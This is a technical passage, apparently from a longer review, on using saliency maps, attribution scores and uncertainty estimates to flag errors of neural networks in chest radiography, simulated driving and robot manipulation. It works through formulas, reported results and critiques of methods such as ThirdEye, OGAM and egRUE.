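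Shapley values come from game theory. They are calculated by adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in the output that each feature causes. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0 without fever or cough, 0.2 with fever alone, 0.1 with cough alone and 0.7 with both. Fever adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes after cough, so its Shapley value is 0.4. Cough's value is 0.3, and the two values add up to the 0.7 predicted with both symptoms. Ten features have about 3.6 million possible orders, so practical methods approximate the average.

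Grad-CAM works on the grids of features inside the network instead of on pixels. Each grid $A^k$ responds to some visual pattern, and its weight is the average gradient of the score $y$ over the grid's $N$ positions:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the map $M$ shows only evidence in favour of the answer. *InFeR* (2025), a robot navigation system, uses the same formula, but its score $y$ measures how unfamiliar the camera view is instead of scoring a diagnosis.

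### Attribution outside the relevant region

The simplest score is the share of the map that falls where it shouldn't. Let $a_p$ be the attribution of cell $p$, scaled so that all the cells add up to 1, and let $c_p$ be the fraction of the cell that lies inside the relevant region. The share outside is

$$s_{\text{out}} = 1 - \sum_p a_p c_p$$

Suppose the radiologist's heatmap has nine cells:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
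|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0 |
| **Centre** | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The chest fills the lower two rows and half of the top middle cell, and a hospital tag sits in the top left corner. The share of saliency inside the chest is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.60, so the share outside is 0.40. An even spread would put 0.28 outside, since the chest covers 6.5 of the nine cells. If 95% of correctly classified radiographs had a share below 0.30 outside the chest, the hospital could set the threshold at 0.30, and this image would trigger an alert.

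If the network instead mistook healthy tissue at the base of the lung for pneumonia, the share of attribution outside the region might be 0.10 and there would be no alert. This is why the chest score of Chapagai and colleagues added so little beyond the model's confidence. A tighter region, such as the lower right lung, would catch more errors but would also flag correct outputs whose maps are slightly off. Someone also has to outline the region in every image, or trust another network to do it. The result also depends on whether the software drops negative attributions or counts their absolute values.

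### Whether the answer survives small changes

Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, use the map to choose which parts of the input to disturb. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the attribution $A_j$ of every feature, using a baseline of zero.
2. Give each feature a probability proportional to $|A_j / x_j|$.
3. Make many altered copies of the input by resetting features to the baseline with these probabilities.
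4. Run the network on the copies. The confidence is the share of copies that get the original answer.

The attribution directs the changes to the pixels that matter. Random changes would mostly miss them, so a large image would need an enormous number of copies. The method needs no training data, labelled calibration cases or second network, so a hospital could use it on a purchased model if it had access to the model's gradients.

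The method relies on the observation that wrong answers often depend on a few features. In one example, a network recognised a photograph of a yawl (a type of sailing boat) and kept that answer when the researchers masked the pixels with the highest attributions. When they added a patch designed to make networks answer "banana", the network did so, but many of the masked copies went back to "yawl". According to a poster from the same project, *Self Improving Cyber Physical System Attribution Based Confidence ABC for Deep Learning*, masking 0.4% of the top attributions changed the labels of nearly 80% of images with such patches. When the researchers rotated handwritten digits by up to 50 degrees, the score fell along with accuracy.

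Like the banana patch, the hospital tag is concentrated evidence, so this score could catch an error caused by the tag. But a small tumour is concentrated evidence too, and covering it should also change a correct answer. The score could therefore be low for the subtle findings that radiologists most need help with.

The mathematical argument for the method also has a weak step. With a zero baseline, $A_j/x_j$ is the average slope between the baseline and the image. Jha and colleagues treat it as the slope at the image by ignoring the function's curvature. For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, the average slope is 0.5 but the local slope is zero. One of the paper's peer reviewers raised this objection in comments published by NeurIPS (2019), but thought the method made sense without the theorem.

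The same reviewer was more concerned that the new method had no clear advantage over Platt scaling, which fits a curve to the network's raw scores using labelled cases and also lowered confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Most developers already have labelled cases set aside, so not needing them is only a small advantage. Another reviewer noted that an attacker who knows about the method could design an image that gets a high confidence score. Jha and colleagues concede that attributions are open to attack but argue that it is harder to fool both the model and its confidence score.

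*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers the method as one possible guard on a machine-learning component. Developers using it would have to justify the assumption that the attributions are accurate, and would probably also need a separate guard to monitor the environment.

### Two early monitors for steering

The review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar et al., 2024) lists "interpretable monitoring" as one of five uses of explanations in driving. Two of the early examples predict when a steering network is about to make an error.

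In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) trained a network to predict the mistakes of PilotNet, which computes a steering angle from a camera image. They trained PilotNet on 54,000 images from one front camera. The second network had the same architecture but took PilotNet's saliency maps as input and predicted the error in the steering angle. An accurate network makes too few mistakes to learn from, so they generated the training maps with a poorly trained version of PilotNet. They classed an error of five degrees as unsafe and compared the saliency-map predictor with one that received the camera images directly.

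| Steering angle | Unsafe errors caught from saliency maps | Unsafe errors caught from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps may do better because they also reflect how the network processed the camera image, while the image itself contains information only about the road. But the paper gives no false-alarm rate, so the predictor that used maps may have caught more errors only because it raised more alarms. Its advantage also disappeared in the sharpest turns, where PilotNet was least accurate. Mohseni and colleagues call their results preliminary and did not compare the predictor with an uncertainty estimate.

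Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, avoided the need for examples of failure. Their monitor learns what saliency maps look like in normal driving and raises an alarm when they look different. It computes a SmoothGrad map for each camera image from 20 noisy copies and reduces it to one of three scores:

- **Average intensity.** The mean brightness of the map.
- **Change over time.** The average difference between one map and the next, on the theory that maps change rapidly when the network is unsure.
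- **Reconstruction error.** An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, learns to rebuild maps from normal driving. It should do badly on an unusual map.

The monitor takes the highest score in each short window of driving, which worked better than taking the mean. To set the threshold, the researchers fitted a probability distribution to the scores from normal, sunny laps and chose the value that only 5% of those scores should exceed.

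The reasoning behind the first two scores is not entirely clear. According to the paper, maps should become dimmer and more scattered before a failure, yet the alarm goes off when the average intensity is high. The printed formula for change over time lets increases and decreases cancel, so a bright spot that moved across the image without changing total brightness would score zero. The software may use absolute differences, since the fitted distribution requires positive scores.

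Stocco and colleagues tested the monitor on 349 failures in which a car left the road in a driving simulator at 30 miles per hour. About a third of these failures came from rain, snow, fog or darkness that the steering network had not seen in training. The rest came from 20 networks in which the researchers deliberately introduced faults, such as wrong labels in the training data. They compared the monitor with SelfOracle, which applies an autoencoder to the camera images instead of the saliency maps. The table gives the results for a one-second window three seconds before the failure, averaged over the three test sets.

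| Score | Failures predicted (recall) | Alarms that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Average intensity | 88% | 54% |
| Change over time | 98% | 44% |
| Reconstruction error | 96% | 44% |
| SelfOracle | 75% | 27% |

The 98% in the paper's abstract came from a setting with a precision of 44%, so more than half of its alarms were false. Precision also depends on how common failures are, and real cars leave the road far less often than these simulated ones did. Even the target false-alarm rate of 5% is high for a driver. If each window lasts about a second, the driver would get roughly three false alarms per minute of normal driving.

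*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) later repeated the measurement with windows matched to each recording's actual frame rate, and reported an average recall of 88% and a precision of 24%.

The results on the faulty networks are the best evidence that the saliency maps add useful information. The change-over-time score predicted all of these networks' failures three seconds ahead, while SelfOracle predicted only 54%. In the milder weather tests, the two had almost the same recall (94% and 93%), although SelfOracle raised more false alarms. This makes sense because a monitor that uses only camera images can detect strange weather but gets little sign of trouble when a defective network drives on a sunny day.

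### Monitors from 2025 and 2026

ThirdEye treats a saliency map as a pattern of pixels and has no information about what the bright pixels represent. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) links the map to objects. It monitors robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a model might be told to "put the bowl on the plate" and reach for the wine bottle.

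The monitor computes a map of the model's attention at most several times a second, weighted by gradients to emphasise regions that affect the next movement. It then uses outlines of the objects to calculate each one's share of the attention. This is the same calculation as in the chest example, but the monitor groups the shares by role: the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competitor among the other objects, the rest, and the robot's own gripper. Grouping by role makes it possible to compare runs with different instructions.

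The monitor compares the sequence of shares with that of a successful run. Two good runs may go at different speeds, so it uses dynamic time warping, which stretches the sequences to find the cheapest alignment:

$$D(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

Here $c(i,j)$ is the difference between moment $i$ of the current run and moment $j$ of the successful one, and $D(i,j)$ is the smallest total difference from aligning the two runs up to those moments. The values of $D$ give two measures. One rises when attention leaves the expected sequence, for example when the robot turns to the wrong object. The other stays high if the full sequence never appears, so it detects a robot that freezes at the start.

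The robot stops if either reading stays above its threshold for three seconds, not counting the first two seconds of the run. Darwish and colleagues set the thresholds with a variant of conformal prediction, using only successful runs and aiming to stop no more than 5% of them. The variant reuses the same runs for several purposes, so conformal prediction's usual guarantee does not apply.

The tests covered four models in a simulated kitchen, on 130 rewordings of ten familiar tasks. Each run lasted up to 20 seconds. The last two columns show how many failures the same stopping rule caught with simpler signals.

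| Model | Failures stopped | Successful runs stopped | Median stop | Attention on named objects only | Robot's movements only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 | 10.3 s | 51% | 72% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 | 9.6 s | 53% | 80% |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 | 11.5 s | 40% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 | 5.0 s | 82% | 100% |

The monitor raises false alarms much less often than ThirdEye. It wrongly stopped 3% to 5% of whole runs, whereas ThirdEye's target allowed false alarms in 5% of individual windows. The share of attention on the named objects, the closest equivalent to the chest score, did poorly on its own. Most of the improvement came from tracking all the roles over time.

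The contribution of the attention maps is less certain. On two of the models, comparing the robot's movements alone in the same way worked as well or slightly better. On OpenVLA-OFT the difference was one failure out of 15. The evidence for using attention maps therefore comes mainly from OpenVLA, where they caught about ten more failures out of 67.

In most of the failures that the monitor missed, the robot attended to the right object but failed to grasp it. A network fails in a similar way when it attends to the lung but classifies the image incorrectly.

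Darwish and colleagues also gave the models 87 new instructions built from the same objects and actions, 24 of which were feasible. None of the models completed any of them. The monitor rejected every case, but because no runs succeeded, this result can't show that the monitor separates good runs from bad. The tests took place only in simulation, where the software provides the exact outline of every object. Replacing most of these outlines with ones from an image-recognition system lowered detection by at most five percentage points. When that system also tracked the gripper, detection on OpenVLA fell from 87% to 76%.

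*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps* (2025) combines maps from several depths of a network, weighted by confidence, to detect unfamiliar images. Deeper layers respond to larger structures, so the combined maps cover both fine and coarse detail.

Other recent monitors use the network's internal activations instead of a saliency map. *SAFE* (2025) trains a failure detector on the internal state of a robot model, using runs that people have labelled as successes or failures. Darwish and colleagues tested a detector of this type and found that it caught between 73% and 100% of failures. It was not clearly better than their own monitor, and it needed examples of failure. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) follows activations from layer to layer in an image classifier. Real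 failures are scarce, so its training data include rotated, shifted and noisy images, which cause more mistakes. The monitor adds about 5% to the size of the network.

Activations contain more information than a saliency map computed from them, so a detector trained on activations has an advantage if labelled failures are available, but its warnings are harder to explain. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) addresses this by relating unreliable perception to the operating conditions, which gives engineers a description in words instead of a heatmap. On its driving data, its monitor kept the vehicle available and increased safety more than other runtime monitors did.

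### Tests of the maps themselves

A monitor based on saliency maps can detect a fault in the network only if the maps depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether they do by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and comparing the maps before and after. In another test, they trained a network on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative signals, produced similar maps even after they randomised the higher layers, while plain gradients and Grad-CAM produced different ones.

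The result counts against particular methods, but other researchers often cite it against saliency maps in general. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) does so, and also reports that Grad-CAM sometimes highlights road edges the driving model never used. It concludes that a driving model should produce its action and a verbal reason in the same pass through the network. That would prevent the explanation from lagging behind the action, but it doesn't guarantee that the words describe what caused the action.

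A saliency map that doesn't depend on the trained weights is effectively a filtered copy of the image, so it could reveal unusual weather but not a defective network. ThirdEye's success with faulty networks suggests that SmoothGrad maps contain more than a filtered image. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a badly steered car drifts towards the edge of the road, which changes the camera view. That change may be how SelfOracle predicted half of these failures three seconds ahead.

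Several researchers have challenged the randomisation test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the results partly reflect the tasks. If an image contains only a digit on a black background, any reasonable map will highlight the digit, whatever the weights are. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) points out that randomising from the output end leaves the earlier layers intact. Features that were strongly active in those layers are likely to affect the output even through random later layers, so a faithful map should not change completely. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how much more complex the map becomes after full randomisation, which avoids judging how similar two maps look.

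These replies weaken the case for using the test to rank methods, but passing it is still only a minimum requirement. A map can depend on the model's weights and still fail to reveal a shortcut, as the experiments with hospital tags and blurred backgrounds showed.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared maps from seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines of the disease. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but all seven methods located findings significantly less well than a human benchmark. Grad-CAM's gap was largest for small findings and those with complex shapes. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the map didn't match the diseased area would therefore raise many alarms on correct outputs.

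Comparing a saliency map with a radiologist's outline tests whether the map is plausible, so a poor match doesn't prove that the map is unfaithful. The network may have used something outside the outline. Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the model was more confident. A badly placed map is therefore partly a sign of low confidence, which the hospital can measure more easily from the model's output probability.

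*XMutant* (2025) recounts another case of disagreement, in which three techniques for explaining network failures gave different explanations for the same inputs. Evidence about which method gives the most reliable warning is still poor. *Multi-Domain Calibration Framework for SAR-XAI* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the LayerCAM method gave the best-calibrated confidence for search-and-rescue robots. But the labels came from file names instead of real outcomes. In the synthetic videos, for example, every third frame counted as positive. We therefore can't tell from this comparison which maps help to detect errors.

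### Maps for software and maps for people

Disagreement between saliency methods matters less when software uses the map. A monitor compares each map with hundreds of earlier ones from the same method, so it needs only a stable statistical link between its score and the model's errors. People don't have to be able to interpret the map, and it might not even have to reflect faithfully how the model produced its output.

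In the hospital-tag experiments, maps of tagged images from the network that relied on the tag had higher average similarity scores than maps from the network that ignored it, and the ranges of these averages did not overlap. Software could set a threshold between the ranges, while a radiologist looking at a single map would see a bright corner in both cases. The threshold works only if someone already knows about the tag, and the scores of individual images may overlap even though the averages do not. The statistical link between maps and errors can also fail at a new hospital, where the maps may shift for reasons unrelated to errors, so the software needs new calibration cases.

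A saliency map shown to a person has to be faithful, because the person will treat the bright area as the reason for the output. The person also has to know what the map looks like when the model is right. Without that comparison, a plausible heatmap can mislead even a clinician into accepting a wrong answer.

In some products, the warning doesn't depend on the saliency map. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) describes one such system, a collision warning for cars that produces a heatmap alongside its prediction to show the driver where the danger might be. The heatmap averages the attention in the network's later layers over recent video frames, with the newest frame counting about 2.7 times as much as the one two steps earlier. In the published examples, the smaller versions of the model produced the tightest maps, centred on the expected point of impact. All of these scenes contained a marked danger,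 so they don't show whether a driver could recognise a false alarm from its map.

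## Combining the two signals into one decision rule

Suppose the radiologist's software computes two numbers for every flag: an uncertainty score, such as the entropy, and a map score, such as the share of attribution outside the chest. There are four main ways to turn them into a single alert:

- Alert if either score crosses its threshold.
- Alert only if both scores cross their thresholds.
- Train a small model on past errors to weigh the two scores against each other.
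- Build the attribution into the uncertainty score, so that doubt about a feature counts for more if the model relies on that feature.

### Alerting on either score or only on both

Suppose the uncertainty score flags 60% of the errors, the map score flags 40%, and each wrongly flags 5% of the correct outputs. Suppose also that the two scores are independent among the errors and among the correct outputs, so within each group a high value of one doesn't change the chance of a high value of the other.

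Under the "either" rule, an error gets through only if both scores miss it, which happens in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of cases. The rule therefore catches 76%. A correct output escapes a false alarm with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so the false-alarm rate is 9.75%. The "both" rule catches 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the errors and raises false alarms on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the correct outputs. For 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, this gives:

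| Rule | Errors caught (of 100) | False alarms (on 900 correct outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty alone | 60 | 45 |
| Map score alone | 40 | 45 |
| Either | 76 | 88 |
| Both | 24 | 2 |

Issuing an alert when either signal indicates a problem suits a response that takes little effort, such as a second reading, while requiring both signals suits a response that could cause serious harm if the alert is wrong, such as stopping a treatment. How often an alert is right also depends on how common errors are.

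The increase from 60 to 76 errors caught overstates the value of the map, because the "either" rule also raises nearly twice as many false alarms. The hospital could reach the same 9.75% false-alarm rate by loosening the threshold on uncertainty alone. If the uncertainty scores of right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, the looser threshold catches about 73% of the errors, so at the same false-alarm rate the map helps catch only about three more errors in every 100.

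This gain shrinks if the two scores miss the same errors. When a model confidently misreads healthy lung tissue, for example, the uncertainty is low and the map is in a plausible place. Let $\beta$ be the share of errors that neither score can catch, and suppose the scores are independent on the rest. If uncertainty catches a share $u$ of all errors and the map score a share $v$, then

$$\text{both} = \frac{uv}{1-\beta}, \qquad \text{either} = u + v - \frac{uv}{1-\beta}$$

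The table shows the effect for $u = 0.6$ and $v = 0.4$. The third column applies the bell-curve assumption to the errors that uncertainty can catch.

| Errors neither score can catch | Caught by "either" | Caught by uncertainty alone at the same false-alarm rate | Caught by "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 24% |
| 20% | 70% | 68% | 30% |
| 30% | 66% | 65% | 34% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

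In the last row, uncertainty catches every error that the map catches. The "both" rule does better as the shared blind spot grows, because the errors that remain visible tend to raise both scores. But the scores can also share false alarms. A blurred image may produce both high entropy and a scattered map even when the model's output is correct. If half of the map's false alarms fall on outputs that uncertainty also flags, the false-alarm rate of the "both" rule is 2.5% instead of 0.25%.

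### Learning how to weigh the scores

Thresholds discard information. An output that is just below both of them raises no alert under either rule, even though two near misses together may be good evidence of an error. Logistic regression keeps the actual values:

$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 U + w_2 S)}}$$

Here $U$ is the uncertainty score, $S$ is the map score, and the software fits the weights $w$ to past outputs known to be right or wrong. If, in the example above, both scores follow bell curves and have no shared blind spot, the best weights catch about 85% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 9.75%. The "either" rule catches 76% at the same rate, so a learned combination could make the map worth having.

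Chapagai and colleagues had some reason to hope for such a gain, because their chest score was almost unrelated to the model's confidence among flagged findings, with correlations no larger than 0.15. They fitted a logistic model on half of the NIH test patients, using two measures of confidence: how far the raw score was from the alarm threshold, and how well the outputs agreed across slightly altered copies of the image. They then added the chest score and measured the change in the area under the curve for detecting wrong flags.

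| Site | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | +0.002 | +0.000 |
| Stanford | −0.009 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi | −0.023 | +0.002 |

Only the loss in Hanoi was clearly different from zero. It occurred because the logistic model's weight for map concentration had the wrong sign for that site. At NIH, among flags with the same confidence, those with maps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the model gave concentration a negative weight. In Hanoi, the relationship was reversed. When the researchers refitted the model with labels from Hanoi, the weight changed from −0.071 to +0.348, but the estimated gain was still only 0.009, and the data were consistent with no gain.

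In a simpler comparison, the map was worse than confidence at filtering out false flags. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were false. Keeping the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest chest scores lowered it to 50.3%. At NIH, keeping the flags with the highest chest scores slightly raised the share that were false, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

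The map score is worth combining with the model's confidence only if it is higher for wrong outputs than for right ones at the hospital where the software runs. It is not enough for the two scores to be almost independent, because a coin toss is also independent of the model's confidence but contains no information about errors.

The chest score was more useful for findings that the network had missed. When the weights were refitted at each site, adding the score raised the area under the curve by 0.030 and 0.052 for the two networks at Stanford, and by 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. The maps were more concentrated for missed findings than for findings that were truly absent, probably because the network had detected real evidence but its output fell below the threshold. The weights fitted at NIH didn't produce these gains, so they had to be refitted on labelled cases from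 the new hospital.

Combining scores should help most when the model's confidence ranks its errors poorly, since there is more room to improve. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) combines softmax confidence with a score computed from the network's internal features, and reports larger gains for classifiers of everyday photographs whose confidence ranked errors badly. The chest radiograph classifiers also had much room to improve, but adding a score based on heatmap position did not produce the expected gain. Internal features may be a better second signal than heatmap position.

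Combining the signals may also add little if both flag the same errors. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of brain tumours on magnetic resonance scans, found that the maps tended to scatter across the image or fall outside the tumour when the network was wrong. These cases also had high entropy, so the software was already deferring them. The study based this on looking at the maps and did not measure the overlap, but the pattern matches the last row of the blind-spot table, where the map finds only errors that uncertainty has already found.

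### Ensembles against saliency maps in driving

If uncertainty alone beats the saliency map by a wide margin, there may be little reason to compute the map. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco compared uncertainty with ThirdEye, a monitor that flags unusual saliency maps. They used the same driving simulator and the same kinds of failure that Stocco and colleagues had used for ThirdEye. The recordings contained 265 failures, caused by unfamiliar weather or darkness and by deliberately faulty steering networks.

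The uncertainty score was the variance of the predicted steering angle across either repeated dropout passes or an ensemble. The researchers trained 138 networks and built ensembles of 2 to 120 members from them. They set the alarm threshold from normal laps, as ThirdEye does. The table gives averages over three test sets and over warnings one, two and three seconds before the car left the road.

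| Monitor | Failures predicted (recall) | Alarms that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 96% | 79% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% |
| 32 dropout passes | 92% | 37% |
| SelfOracle (camera images) | 79% | 60% |
| ThirdEye (saliency maps) | 88% | 24% |

The ensembles were also much faster than ThirdEye. An ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image and one of fifty took 17.7, while ThirdEye took about 105 times as long as an ensemble because it computed a saliency map for every image. Dropout performed much worse than the ensembles, so the type of uncertainty estimate mattered as much as the choice between uncertainty estimates and saliency maps.

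In the most extreme weather, the ensembles of five and ten networks had a precision of only 42%, so more than half of their alarms were false. The researchers consider these sizes practical for a car. They write in the paper's abstract that the ensembles detect most failures without any false alarms, which is almost true of the largest one. They picked each monitor's threshold by its results on the same recordings, so all of the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

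The results for faulty networks probably don't reflect those networks' uncertainty about their own output. The ensembles contained only networks that could drive several laps without mishap, and they appear to have scored recordings of the faulty networks' drives. Their disagreement would then come from the car's unusual position on the road. This is still a perfectly good way to build a monitor, using competent networks to check another network's driving.

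An "either" rule that included ThirdEye's maps might still have caught some failures that the ensembles missed. Three seconds ahead, ThirdEye predicted 91% of the faulty networks' failures, while the ensembles in the table predicted 81% to 87%. However, ThirdEye's higher recall may only reflect its looser threshold, since 59% of its alarms were false. Grewal and colleagues did not test any combination of the two. They expected dropout combined with ThirdEye to do no better than an ensemble because it would need more computing power, but that reason does not address how many failures the combination would catch.

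### When both signals are weak

A map can add little to an ensemble that predicts 94% of failures. In *Beyond segmentation accuracy*, Bricout, Hardman and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite problem, an uncertainty score that hardly identifies errors. Their network outlines fluid-filled pipes in ultrasound images of a test object that hospital physicists use to check scanners. They had 162 images from ten probes and measured uncertainty by entropy and by the variance across 20 dropout passes. Neither measure correlated more strongly than 0.4 with outline quality.

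The network failed completely on seven images. On three it marked no pipe, which software can detect with certainty by checking for an empty outline. On the other four it marked the wrong pipe. In total, 23 of the 159 non-empty outlines were poor. An alert based on average entropy caught 22 of the 23, but it was useless because it flagged 99% of all the images. This happened partly because the researchers preferred thresholds that caught every poor outline in the tuning data, so a single poor outline with low entropy was enough to lower the threshold to a level that almost every image exceeds.

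Grad-CAM maps from the network's last layers correlated more strongly with the quality of the network's outline. The share of the map inside the true pipe had an average correlation of 0.60, but calculating it requires an expert's outline, which doesn't exist for a new image. The spread of the map can be calculated without one and had an average correlation of 0.66. The correlations varied considerably between subsets of the data, and Bricout and colleagues did not turn the spread into an alert or combine it with entropy.

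In the ultrasound images, better outlines had more spread-out maps, whereas in the brain scans a scattered map was a sign of error. This may be because a fully outlined pipe covers more of the image than a fragment does. A rule that treats scattered maps as suspicious would have worked backwards on the ultrasound images, just as the weight learned at NIH did in Hanoi. Anyone combining a map score with uncertainty therefore has to check on local, labelled cases whether a higher score indicates a better or a worse output.

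### Weighting uncertainty by attribution

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, combine the signals at an earlier stage. Their method, egRUE, computes the uncertainty from an attribution instead of setting two finished scores side by side. It has four steps:

1. An encoder compresses the input into a small set of features, from which the network makes its prediction.
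2. A decoder, trained on the same data, tries to rebuild the original input from the compressed features. The size of its mistake on each input feature is that feature's reconstruction error. Large errors suggest that the input is unlike the training data.
3. An attribution method called expected gradients estimates how much each input feature contributed to the prediction. It resembles integrated gradients but uses many training cases as baselines instead of a single one. The absolute attributions, scaled to add up to 1, become weights.
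4. The uncertainty is the weighted sum of the reconstruction errors.

In symbols,

$$\sigma(x) = \sum_j \omega_j\,|x_j - \hat{x}_j|, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_k |\phi_k|}$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the rebuilt value of feature $j$ and $\phi_j$ is its attribution.

Suppose a model uses three features, and their reconstruction errors are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The unweighted sum is 0.8, regardless of how the model uses the features. The weighted score depends on whether the model relied on the badly rebuilt feature:

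| Weights | Contributions | egRUE score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.48 + 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.50 |

The contributions also form an uncertainty attribution, showing how much each feature adds to the total uncertainty. In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man who smoked but was otherwise healthy. The uncertainty was 0.916, of which the feature "smoker" contributed 0.48. An oncologist commented that a yes or no was not enough and that the model needed data on how much he smoked.

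The weights are sensible only if the model relies on the right features. If it ignores an unfamiliar implant that should have changed its answer, the implant gets a low weight and adds little to the score. The score can also miss familiar shortcuts. If rulers were common in the training images of skin lesions, the decoder can reconstruct a ruler with little error, so the score stays low even if the attribution puts all its weight on the ruler. The method is therefore unlikely to catch the confident errors that a saliency map has the best chance of revealing.

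### Tests of egRUE

Wang and colleagues tested the method on four medical data sets. Two came from a health study of ethnic Chinese adults in Singapore, with records of their diet, genetics and habits. The lung cancer set covered 17,464 people and the colorectal cancer set covered 20,689. The other two sets contained 109,309 retinal scans and 17,092 microscope images of blood cells. They added pictures from other sources to make the image tests harder.

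The largest gains were in recognising unfamiliar images. The table gives the area under the curve for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | egRUE | Deep ensemble | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Same conditions, another source | 0.961 | 0.739 | 0.674 |
| Retina | New eye conditions | 0.977 | 0.497 | 0.386 |
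| Retina | Chest X-rays | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.826 |
| Blood cells | Same cell types, another source | 0.997 | 0.847 | 0.657 |
| Blood cells | New cell types from bone marrow | 0.946 | 0.943 | 0.884 |
| Blood cells | Chest X-rays | 0.998 | 0.798 | 0.670 |

A score that recognises unfamiliar sources does not necessarily recognise errors. If a hospital bought a new scanner, a score that separates the two sources almost perfectly might raise an alert on nearly every image, including those the model reads correctly. egRUE was only slightly better than the deep ensemble at detecting wrong outputs on the retinal scans, with areas under the curve of 0.786 and 0.757. Part of that lead may come from the added pictures, since egRUE is good at spotting them and the model probably gets more of them wrong.

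On the tabular data, plain entropy was about as good as egRUE. For lung cancer, the area under the curve for detecting errors was 0.835 with egRUE and 0.814 with entropy, a difference much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. For colorectal cancer, both scored 0.812, but entropy tracked the size of the error better, with a correlation of 0.703 compared with 0.602 for egRUE. Among the colorectal outputs that each score rated most certain, 1.6% were wrong with egRUE and none with entropy. For lung cancer, 0.8% were wrong with egRUE and 2.6% with entropy.

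The most relevant comparison for combining the signals is between the weighted score and the plain sum of reconstruction errors. Weighting slightly lowered the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better), from 0.129 to 0.120 on the retinal scans and from 0.142 to 0.139 on the blood cells, but both changes were smaller than the variation between runs. The paper does not make this comparison for the separate tests on unfamiliar images, so the large gains there may come mostly from the decoder rather than attribution.

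Wang and colleagues also prove that the prediction error lies between two fixed multiples of the uncertainty score if every layer of the network is linear and invertible, so that no layer loses information. Real networks are not linear, and an encoder that compresses its input is not invertible. If the bound held in practice, the network would never make a wrong prediction for an input that the decoder rebuilt perfectly.

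The weighted version of the bound has a further problem. Its upper limit divides by the smallest weight, which depends on the input, so the limit is not a fixed multiple. The researchers prove that any feature the model ignores gets a weight of zero, which they present as a desirable property of their method, but even one such feature makes the limit infinite. The case for egRUE therefore rests on the experiments.

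### Five experts and nine blood cells

The researchers also ran a small study with five medical experts. Each expert saw nine images of blood cells: three with correct predictions and low uncertainty, three with wrong predictions and high uncertainty, and three with wrong predictions and low uncertainty. The experts first saw the image, the prediction and the uncertainty score, and stated how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw the uncertainty attribution and said whether it had changed their confidence.

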